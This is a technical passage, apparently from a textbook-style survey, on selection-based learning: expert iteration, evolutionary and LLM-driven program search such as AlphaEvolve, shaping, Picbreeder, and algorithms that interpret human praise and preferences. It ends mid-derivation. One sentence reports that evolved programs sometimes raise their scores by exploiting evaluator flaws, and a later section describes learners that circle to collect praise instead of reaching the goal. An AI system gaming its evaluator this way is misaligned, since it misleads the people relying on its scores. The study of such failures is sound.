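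REINFORCE and retraining diverge after the first update because REINFORCE draws new attempts from the changed policy, while retraining continues on the old ones. If the model learned to copy the accepted attempts perfectly, each would become 1/p times as likely as before, where p is the original probability that an attempt is accepted, and the model would no longer produce the rejected ones. Best-of-n approaches the same distribution as n grows.

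When success depends partly on chance, one round is not enough. Take the two buttons that succeed on 10% and 20% of presses, and a learner that presses them equally often. Two thirds of its successes come from the better button, so a learner that copies its successes will press that button two thirds of the time. In the next round the share is four fifths, and after five rounds it is about 97%. In general, if action a succeeds with probability q(a) and the average success rate is J, each round changes its probability to

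π_new(a) = π(a) q(a) / J.

Biologists use the same equation for natural selection between types that reproduce at different rates. The equation assumes that each round has enough presses for chance variation to average out.

*RL-STaR* (2024) gives conditions under which the STaR loop keeps improving and approaches the best policy, even when some accepted reasoning contains errors. One condition is that the pretrained model is good enough to begin with. In the original STaR experiments, GPT-2 was too weak to get started, even on arithmetic.

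Answers that are easy to guess cause a different problem, because a lucky guess gets the whole attempt accepted, including its reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 20% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 60% right, and two thirds of the accepted attempts are guesses with worthless reasoning. If each question had 100 possible answers, guesses would make up only about 4% of the accepted attempts. *STaR* reports many poor explanations on tasks with a high chance of guessing correctly, and leaves open how to filter them out.

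### Evolutionary algorithms

Expert iteration needs a learner that can be trained on examples. Evolutionary algorithms need only candidates that can be changed at random and compared. Suppose each candidate is a list of 20 numbers describing a wing, and a simulator scores its lift. A genetic algorithm would proceed as follows:

1. Create a population of random lists.
2. Score every list in the simulator.
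3. Choose parents, giving better lists a higher chance.
4. Combine pairs of parents, for example by taking the first eight numbers from one and the rest from the other. This is called crossover.
5. Change a few numbers at random, which is called mutation.
6. Replace the old population with the new lists, often keeping the best old one, and return to step 2.

Crossover helps if different parts of a good list work well on their own. If the front of a wing works only with the back of that same wing, combining two good wings may produce a bad one.

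An evolution strategy keeps a central list m instead of a population. It creates n variants by adding random noise σεᵢ to m, scores them, and moves m to the average of the best few. Some versions use all the variants and weight each by its score Rᵢ:

m ← m + (α / nσ) Σ Rᵢ εᵢ.

This is REINFORCE with the whole list as the action, because εᵢ/σ is the direction in which moving m makes variant i more likely. Selection and gradient learning therefore overlap. Unlike the usual policy gradient, this algorithm samples whole candidates, so it works without any information about a candidate's internals. But it can identify which of the 20 numbers matter only by trial and error. That becomes difficult with millions of numbers, since each variant changes them all and receives one score. Valiant's theory of evolvability concerns which behaviours this kind of process can reach in a reasonable time.

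Selection can also remove the variation it depends on. If one candidate in a population of 150 and its descendants each leave twice as many offspring as the others, they make up more than half of the population after eight generations. Unless mutation restores the lost variety, the search then explores only behaviours close to that candidate's.

One remedy is to divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes another, MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into cells by chosen features, such as a wing's length and thickness, and keeps the best candidate in each cell. A long thin wing then competes only with other long thin wings, so it can survive even if short thick wings currently score higher. One of its descendants may later overtake them.

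### Program search with language models

Random changes work poorly on computer programs because most stop the program from running. A language model can propose changes that make sense. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, used a language model to rewrite short Python functions and kept the versions that scored well. According to *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), FunSearch found new constructions for the cap set problem, which concerns large sets of points with no three in a line, and new ways to pack items into bins as the items arrive.

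Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system takes earlier programs from a database and prompts language models to modify them. It then runs and scores the new programs and adds only the best correct ones to the database. The language models' weights do not change, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, so whatever the system learns about a problem is in the database.

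AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems, and beat it on about 20%, according to *The Little Scientist* (2026). In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evolving programs were usually search algorithms, instead of programs that directly wrote down a solution. This lets one compute-intensive call to a language model start a long search that takes little compute. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system proposed a circuit design that went into the company's next AI chips.

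A result on Ramsey numbers shows how the whole loop works. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every graph with n points contains either r points that are all connected to each other or s points with no lines between them. One graph with n points and neither pattern therefore proves that R(r, s) is at least n + 1. Such graphs are hard to find, but for the sizes in question a computer can check them by counting how often the two patterns occur.

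*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for search algorithms that find larger graphs. The first program returned an empty graph. In each round, the system chose a parent program based on its past performance, and a language model modified it. The new program produced two graphs, a main one and a larger "prospect" that could still contain forbidden patterns.

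The evaluator gave −1 if the main graph contained a forbidden pattern. Otherwise, the score was the number of points, doubled if it equalled the record and quadrupled if it exceeded it. For R(4, 13), where the record graph had 137 points, valid graphs with 136, 137 and 138 points scored 136, 274 and 552. The prospect could add up to half a point:

bonus = ½ max(0, 1 − V/E).

Here V is the number of forbidden patterns in the prospect and E is the number expected in a random graph of the same size. The bonus let the system distinguish between programs whose main graphs were equally large. Because the bonus was worth less than one extra point in the main graph, a promising but unsuccessful prospect could never lift a program above one with a larger main graph.

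Nagda and colleagues improved nine lower bounds:

| Ramsey number | Previous lower bound | New lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| R(3, 13) | 60 | 61 |
| R(3, 18) | 99 | 100 |
| R(4, 13) | 138 | 139 |
| R(4, 14) | 147 | 148 |
| R(4, 15) | 158 | 159 |
| R(4, 16) | 170 | 174 |
| R(4, 18) | 205 | 209 |
| R(4, 19) | 213 | 219 |
| R(4, 20) | 234 | 237 |

The program for R(3, 13) first builds a symmetrical graph by placing the points in a circle and connecting those at certain distances. It then adds one point at a time. If the graph contains 12 points with no lines between them, the new point must connect to at least one of them, or there would be 13 points with no lines between them. The program briefly tests several ways of connecting the new point and refines the most promising one. If triangles are the main remaining problem, it raises the penalty for them.

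Nobody had found these graphs before, so the judge could not have compared them with a known answer. But the language model had prior knowledge. For R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), it wrote out the known graphs from memory, and its program for R(4, 13) started from the same kind of algebraic graph as an earlier human-designed search. Each program also seemed to work only for its own Ramsey number. Because Nagda and colleagues compare their results with earlier human-designed searches, they do not show how much came from selection and how much from the model's knowledge.

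Other studies suggest that selection sometimes contributes little. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, reports ten records for packing circles into a square, at a cost of $27.72. The loop kept the single best program and prompted a language model for a replacement 14 times. But the starting program had already beaten all ten previous records before any selection. The total score then rose by only about 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98, and nearly all of that gain came from the first $4.96 of spending.

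Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four of these agents on 16 tasks, with 100 rounds per run. The best program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the rounds went to branches that did not lead to it. About 30% of the lines added during the search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score.

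*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple methods can match elaborate evolutionary systems. *AgentDiscover* (2026) cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets, in which none was reliably better than a simple baseline. It therefore lets the language model decide which earlier programs to look at. *The Little Scientist* has an agent predict why a change should help and then study the cases where it failed. This gives the agent more to learn from than a single score, but each step has to wait for the previous one, whereas evolutionary search can test many programs at once.

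All these systems depend on the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve's programs sometimes raise their score by exploiting flaws in the evaluator, for example by returning an unexpected type of data.

### Shaping and selection by consequences

A person can also do the selecting. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals by "shaping", or reinforcing successive approximations to the desired behaviour. To teach a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, the trainer first gives it food for turning slightly towards the spot. Once it does this often, the trainer waits for a step in that direction, then for the head to come near the spot, and finally for a peck. At each stage, the pigeon's behaviour varies and the trainer rewards the variations closest to the goal, without demonstrating anything.

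Shaping can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose the full behaviour occurs by chance once in a million attempts, but consists of six stages, each of which occurs once in ten attempts after the animal has learned the one before. Waiting for the full behaviour takes a million attempts on average, while waiting for each stage in turn takes about 60, plus the repetitions needed to make each stage a habit. The trainer has to know which early behaviours lead to the full behaviour, but does not have to be able to perform it.

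*Selection by consequences* (Skinner, 1984), first published in 1981, argues that the same principle explains much more than training. It describes human behaviour as the product of natural selection acting on the species, reinforcement acting on the individual, and the evolution of cultures. Reinforcement lets an individual acquire behaviour that its ancestors never needed. In Skinner's account, a culture evolves through the effects of its practices on the group, rather than through the rewards its members receive.

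The comparison between reinforcement and natural selection is exact in simple cases, such as the two-button learner that copies its successes. It is looser for real animals, because a peck does not produce copies of itself the way an organism passes on its genes. Reinforcement changes the animal, which may then behave differently in situations it has never met. Skinner's account explains why useful behaviour can appear without anyone designing it, but it doesn't specify what changes inside the animal.

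### Picbreeder and the problem of setting a target

Unlike a trainer who shapes behaviour, the person choosing in interactive evolution may not have a goal. Richard Dawkins's Biomorphs program, from his book *The Blind Watchmaker*, let a user breed simple drawings by repeatedly choosing a favourite. Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, extended this to a large community. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced 15 new images from them. Users could publish the results, and others could breed from those. They published over 10,000 images, and the site as a whole had no target, according to *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017).

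Each image came from a small neural network that took a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and output a brightness or colour. Mutations changed the network's connections or added new parts, so a small mutation could alter the whole image. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, was breeding an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car.

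In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether evolution could find such images again if they were the target. They chose six images from Picbreeder and used the same evolutionary algorithm and kind of network, but replaced the users with a score for resemblance to the target. The score compared the brightness of each pixel and the differences between neighbouring pixels. Each run had a population of 150 instead of 15 and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

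| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

For the two simplest images, even successful runs produced networks about two to four times as large as the originals. Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that the steps leading to an image need not look like it. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept them because they were appealing in themselves. Selecting for resemblance to a skull would have discarded them, and a more accurate measure of resemblance would make this problem worse.

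Woolley and Stanley chose the six images after users had found them, so the experiment does not show that searching without a target is a better way to reach a particular image. Picbreeder users found the Skull once, but might not find it again in a thousand further attempts. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that breeding it again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person trying to do so. The users succeeded at finding something interesting, which is much easier than finding one particular skull.

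Later work also suggests that the target was not the only obstacle. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) tried to match user-made images with quality-diversity search, the family of methods that includes MAP-Elites. This worked far better than selecting only for the objective. Keeping a variety of candidates can therefore preserve useful intermediate steps even when there is a target.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced the Skull with gradient descent. They gave the network the correct colour of every pixel, which is instructive feedback, whereas Woolley and Stanley's algorithm received only one score per image. The copy looked the same as the original, but gradient descent failed on the network's evolved structure and succeeded only after they rearranged it into regular layers.

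Changing a single connection in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the trained copy distorted the image. This supports Woolley and Stanley's claim that the way a solution is found affects how easy it is to build on. However, Kumar and colleagues examined only three images in depth, all from Picbreeder.

The people choosing the images also mattered. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images replaced the users. In runs of 2,000 sessions each, the models often published dozens of slight variations on the same form. Their collections scored 0.614 on a measure of visual variety, compared with 0.612 for random choices and 0.681 for the human collection. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised the score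 to 0.665, but 10–20% of the images were then noisy patterns. Removing the target was therefore not enough to reproduce the human users' results.

A target helps when the score rewards the steps that lead to it. In the Ramsey search, a valid smaller graph is often a good starting point for a larger one, so a score based on size works. In shaping, the trainer chooses the steps, but nobody knew the steps to the Skull until users had taken them.

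### Selection compared with gradient learning

Selection is easy to set up because it only requires running candidates and comparing them, but each comparison provides little information. Picking one winner out of 16 conveys at most 4 bits. If Picbreeder's users had picked one parent out of 15 in each of the Skull's 74 generations, their choices would have conveyed at most 289 bits. Gradient learning also starts from a limited judgement, but it can calculate how changing each of a network's weights would affect the probability of the attempt, whereas mutation has to find useful changes by trying them.

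Training takes more compute at first, but it can make later attempts better. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single unsolved problem, updating the model's weights during the search. The method, TTT-Discover, set new records on almost all the problems it attempted. According to *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), it used 25,600 attempts over about 50 updates, and its developers did not compare it with best-of-n using equal compute. In that paper's own tests on code generation, with 320 attempts, performance peaked after one or two updates and then fell. The paper attributes the difference to how often attempts earn a useful reward. When such rewards are frequent, a few updates exhaust the benefit, but when they are rare, longer training may help.

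Both approaches can lose diversity. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 4% of the time and by another 1% of the time. If it learns to copy its successes perfectly, it keeps the same ratio and uses the methods 80% and 20% of the time. But if the developer keeps only ten successes, there is an 11% chance that none uses the rarer method, and training on those ten could eliminate that method. An evolutionary search can avoid this by storing an example of each method in an archive, even if one scores lower. A policy trained by gradients has no such archive unless developers add one.

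Selection also works without a numerical score. A Picbreeder user only has to click on an image, and an algorithm that keeps the top half of a population keeps the same candidates whether the best one scores 11 or 11,000. REINFORCE needs a number, and the size of that number affects the update. Developers can convert choices into numbers, for example +1 for the preferred attempt and −1 for the other, but they have to decide how large the numbers should be. A person can also pick the most promising of 15 failures without designing a finer score, such as the prospect bonus in the Ramsey search.

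## What a human trainer's praise and blame mean

Picbreeder's users picked whole images, but a person who trains an animal or a robot usually comments on single actions as they happen. Suppose someone is teaching a virtual dog to walk to a house and says "good" when it takes a step along the path. The word could mean that the dog has earned a treat, that the step will lead somewhere useful, that the dog did better than usual, or just that the step was correct. The learner's update rule has to be based on one of these meanings, and the wrong choice can produce behaviour the trainer never wanted. The table lists five interpretations, each with an algorithm that uses it.

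| What "good" means | What the learner does with it | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A reward, like food or money | Tries to collect as much as possible over time | Q-learning |
| A forecast of where the action leads | Predicts the feedback for each action and picks the highest | TAMER |
| Better than the learner's usual behaviour | Makes the action more likely | COACH |
| A "correct" label, which may be mistaken | Counts the labels for and against | Advise |
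| A message that depends on the trainer's habits | Infers what praise, blame and silence each indicate | I-SABL |

### Praise as a reward to collect

The simplest method counts "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1 and leaves the rest to ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner tries to maximise the total

f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …,

where f₁ is the feedback on its next action, f₂ the feedback on the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later feedback counts. With γ = 0, only the next comment matters. With γ = 1, all future comments count equally.

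Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of this total for each action a in each situation s. If an action receives feedback f and leads to situation s′, the estimate becomes

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [f + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Praise for a late step therefore also raises the estimates for the earlier steps that led to it.

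A learner that maximizes total future praise minus blame fails to reach the goal if it can walk in a circle that earns more praise than blame. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. With no discounting (γ = 1), circling forever earns an infinite total, which exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. Slight discounting does not help much. At γ = 0.99, a circle that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, more than a single bonus of 20 for finishing.

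Such circles are likely because people praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained learners to play Tetris or to drive an underpowered simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment even though their learners could not clear ten lines in a game.

To test the effect, Knox and Stone fitted a model to the feedback of each of the 19 car trainers and let new learners collect the predicted praise. With γ = 1, all 19 learners failed to reach the top within 400 steps, the worst possible result. With γ = 0.99, 18 failed. Yet with every model, the learner collected more predicted praise at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing learners, and all five were going round in circles.

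These trainers had originally taught a learner that considered only immediate feedback, so they may have adapted their praise to it. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained learners in real time in a maze of 30 squares, with each learner using one of five discount factors. The higher the factor, the fewer learners reached the goal reliably. Of the 42 people, 35 gave feedback that a learner could gain from by repeating at least one loop of moves, including half of those who had punished more than they praised.

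Setting γ to 0 removes the problem, but it also limits what a trainer can teach. The learner can find out which action the trainer likes in each place, but not what the goal is. If it knew the goal, it could find a better route than the trainer's, or a new one when something blocks the old one. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found a partial remedy, which was to let the task continue after the learner reached the goal, so that finishing no longer ended the praise. People could then train learners that took future praise into account. However, the problem returned when the learner updated its estimates mostly for nearby squares, as it might have to in a larger task.

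### Why people praise in circles

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people expect a learner to try to collect praise or to treat it as a comment on its behavior. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Each person saw 24 dogs make one move each, which together covered every possible move on a small grid. They responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, and the researchers coded the responses from −1 to +1.

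They then added up the responses along a six-step loop that follows the path and returns through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a dog that wanted treats would have gained by repeating the loop and trampling the flowers each time. People knew that dogs like praise, since 92% thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. They seem to have expected the dog to take a scolding as "wrong" and praise as "right", and to want to do the right thing.

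People based their feedback on different things. Seventeen praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 praised any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog that seeks praise could keep collecting it by walking back and forth. Only one person gave feedback that suited such a dog.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. As the dog improved, they praised correct steps less but didn't stop. On the last day the dog walked the loop, and each trainer's responses added up to +0.67 on average, with a positive total for 24 of the 37. The dog's moves followed a fixed script, so no trainer saw it repeat the loop to get more praise. Trainers who had seen that might have changed their feedback.

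Trainers change their methods when they see how a learner responds. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning, and people sent positive or negative messages with the mouse. All but one succeeded. On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive, and most people already sent more positive than negative messages in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement.

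People could also click on an object to show what a message was about. The instructions described messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people praised the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf, because they wanted Sophie to pick it up next. The algorithm ignored which object they had clicked on, so praise meant for the next action reinforced whatever Sophie had just done. Many people noticed that clicking on objects had no special effect and stopped doing it. Participants sent more messages overall as training went on, although the researchers had expected fewer, and explained that they had realised their feedback was working.

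### Praise as a forecast

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) ignores future praise. Knox, Taylor and Stone justify this in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* by pointing out that trainers already consider where an action leads. When a person praises a step towards the house, the praise reflects what that step leads to, so adding later praise would count the same benefit twice.

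TAMER works in three steps:

1. Match each comment to the actions it might refer to. People react with a delay, so if the learner acts several times a second, TAMER spreads the comment over several recent actions.
2. Fit a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback for action a in situation s.
3. Choose the action with the highest predicted feedback.

If the model is a simple table, a comment h changes one entry:

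Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)].

This is the Q-learning update with γ = 0. The dog in the garden has no reason to circle, because it compares only the moves currently available, and the move towards the house has received the best feedback.

The trainer doesn't need to be good at the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses a deep neural network. The trainers also attempted the task, and the learner ended up better at it than they were.

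When people can do the task, though, demonstrations may work better than feedback. Knox and colleagues had 16 students teach two simple control tasks both ways, and the learners did better on both tasks when taught by demonstration. This was a small pilot study without significance tests, and students who gave feedback after teaching by demonstration did almost as well as those who demonstrated second. The researchers concluded that people need more preparation to teach by feedback. Most of the students had probably steered something in a video game before, but few had trained anything by pressing a praise button.

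TAMER learns to predict the size of the trainer's feedback, so praise can discourage the action it follows. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) taught a small wheeled robot to stay put when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large total. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was much smaller than the model had predicted for staying, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for moving.

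### Praise as a comparison with usual behaviour

A trainer can give a learner less praise after it improves and still be consistent. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback on the same step depends on what the learner did before. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. A bad dog cut straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

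In the third round, every dog took the detour. People rated each step from −50 to 50. On average, they gave the first step of the detour +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. They praised the dog that had been bad because the step was an improvement for it, but criticized the other two dogs for the same step.

COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, builds this into the update. It assumes that feedback measures the action's advantage,

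A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the average value of the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. If the learner almost always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about +5. If it almost always takes the best, the same middle route has an advantage of about −5. Once the learner has adopted an action completely, the action's advantage is zero, so the trainer can stop commenting on it.

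The update puts the trainer's comment f where REINFORCE would put the score:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ ln π(a).

In effect, the trainer has already subtracted the baseline. Praise of any size makes the action more likely and silence changes nothing, so the robot with the ball would not have unlearned what it was taught.

The dog experiment supports the idea that feedback depends on past behaviour, but not the exact formula. An alright dog that took its usual detour had not changed, so its advantage was about zero, yet people gave it −18.3. The good dog had got worse and should have received the lowest score under the formula, but its average did not differ significantly from the alright dog's. People probably compared the step with the goal they had in mind as well as with the dog's record.

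MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on the wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the algorithm applied each comment to the action of six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds. It also kept a running record of recent directions of change,

e ← λe + ∇ ln π(a),

and moved θ along e, so that one comment could affect a series of actions. For ordinary comments of +1 or −1, λ was 0.95, which gives a memory of roughly 20 steps, or two thirds of a second. For a special reward of +4, it was 0.9999, which stretches the memory to about five and a half minutes.

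This long memory let the trainer teach the robot with a lure, as people do with dogs. The trainer first taught it to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave it feedback of +4 when it arrived. Afterwards, it drove to the cylinder without the ball. The robot learned each of five behaviours in under two minutes with COACH, but learned only the three simpler ones with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that suit COACH, so an untrained person might find a smaller difference.

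COACH has no discount factor γ, which can lead it to the wrong policy. Suppose going left earns 4 points and then 10 on the next step, while going right earns 10 points immediately and nothing afterwards. Left is better only if 4 + 10γ > 10, so for γ below 0.6 the learner should go right, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) fixes this with a variant called E-COACH, which multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ and drops λ.

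E-COACH provably converges with three kinds of consistent feedback: the immediate reward, the advantage, or a 1 for the action the trainer wanted and a 0 for any other. The proof for the third kind relies on the fact that a learner that always does what the trainer wants earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any mistake removes a term. This assumes that the learner can keep earning 1s forever. If the 1s stop at the goal, the praise loop can return. With γ = 0.9, a learner one step from the goal earns 1 by finishing, but 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … ≈ 4.7 by repeatedly stepping away for 0 and back for 1.

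Shah and colleagues note that people do not typically give immediate rewards, citing later experiments by Ho's group. A proof that covers several kinds of feedback is therefore useful, but real trainers may mix these kinds or switch between them during a session.

### Praise as a label that may be wrong

Advise, an algorithm from 2013, avoids the question of how much a comment is worth. It treats each one as a vote on whether the action was the right one, and assumes that the trainer votes correctly with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" votes, the probability that it is right is

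C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ),

as Zhang and colleagues explain. Suppose the trainer is 80% reliable and an action has three more approvals than disapprovals. The probability is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520, or about 98.5%.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the action starts with an even chance of being right. This trainer is four times as likely to approve a right action as a wrong one, so each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by four. Each disapproval divides them by four. Three net approvals give odds of 64 to 1, whether the votes were three to none or ten to seven. If the trainer is 60% reliable, three net approvals give about a 77% chance that the action is right.

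Advise handles slips of the finger well, because they are unlikely to happen three times in a row. It does badly when a trainer has misunderstood the task, because the trainer repeats the same mistake and each repetition strengthens the algorithm's wrong estimate. Trainers who praise improvement also mislead it. Trainers praised the formerly bad dog for a detour that nobody wanted it to keep taking, and Advise would have counted that praise as evidence that the detour was right.

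### What silence means

Trainers often say nothing. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that counting silence as zero is ambiguous. Zero is better than −1, so the learner might keep doing what it did, but worse than +1, so it might try something else.

Silence has a clear meaning if the trainer has regular habits. A dog trainer who gives treats for correct actions and ignores mistakes conveys "wrong" by doing nothing. A supervisor who speaks up only when something goes wrong conveys "right" in the same way. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe these habits with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. The chance of silence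 is then

(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct action, and

εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong one.

With a trainer who mostly gives treats (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05), silence follows a correct action 14% of the time and a wrong one 86% of the time, so a single silence lowers the odds that the action was correct by a factor of about six. With a trainer who mostly punishes, with the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, silence raises those odds by the same factor. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information.

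Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. SABL must be given the trainer's habits in advance, while I-SABL infers them from situations where earlier feedback has made the right action clear. In their experiments, a virtual dog had to chase away rats that appeared at 12 points around a field. Volunteers, many of them from dog-training groups, gave mostly rewards and few punishments in 125 of 227 sessions and used both freely in 93. Paid online workers, by contrast, used both in 151 of the 178 sessions where the learner looked like a dog.

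In the first study, a version of SABL that ignored silence learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers and averaged it. Because this version ignored silence, its advantage came from treating comments as labels, and perhaps from counting only the last comment on each action, which let trainers correct a mistake immediately. In the second study, I-SABL, which interprets silence, learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored it, so interpreting silence helped.

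A learner that wrongly guesses a trainer's habits can do worse than one that ignores silence. In simulations, a learner that expected mostly punishments from a trainer who mostly gave rewards failed to find the right behaviour in most runs, because it took the trainer's silence after a mistake as approval. A trainer's habits can also change during a session. One participant rewarded every correct move at first but only some later, so silence after a correct move became more common as the dog improved.

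### From comments to comparisons

All these methods require a person to judge single actions. This is difficult if the learner has an unfamiliar body, such as a simulated robot with many joints, because a good movement of one joint may be hard to recognize. It is easier to watch two short clips and pick the better one. As on Picbreeder, the person doesn't have to give scores or keep them on a consistent scale.

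To turn such choices into a reward, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their games. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

A reward model is a neural network trained to assign rewards that predict which of two options, A or B, a person will choose. If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher and to 88% if it is two points higher. After a person chooses A, training raises its reward, r(A), and lowers r(B) in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model had given to that choice. The lower P was, the more the rewards change.

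The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two clips' rewards, so comparisons don't determine the zero point. If both clips are equally long, adding one point to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices, but it can change what the learner should do. In a task that ends at the goal, the extra points give the learner a reason to delay finishing, as with the praise loops. Developers have to set the zero point some other way.

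Christiano and colleagues made this approach work with deep neural networks in 2017. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, people watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one. The system fitted a reward model to these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the learner on the model's rewards. To save people effort, the system fitted several reward models and showed people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. People had to judge as little as 1% of what the learner did.

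In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Each choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so the person supplied at most about 900 bits of information. Nobody demonstrated the movement or worked out the forces on the joints, but the person knew what a backflip looks like. So few judgements were enough because the reward model could score any number of new attempts without more human input.

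A follow-up added human demonstrations to the comparisons and assumed that people would always prefer the human's clip to the learner's. That assumption helps early in training but becomes false once the learner outperforms the person, as the Deep TAMER learner did.

### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Chatbot developers adopted the same method, using pairs of written answers to the same request instead of clips. They also subtract a penalty from the reward, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model π₀, to keep the language model from drifting too far from the original.

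The penalty makes a shortcut possible. For any reward r, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z.

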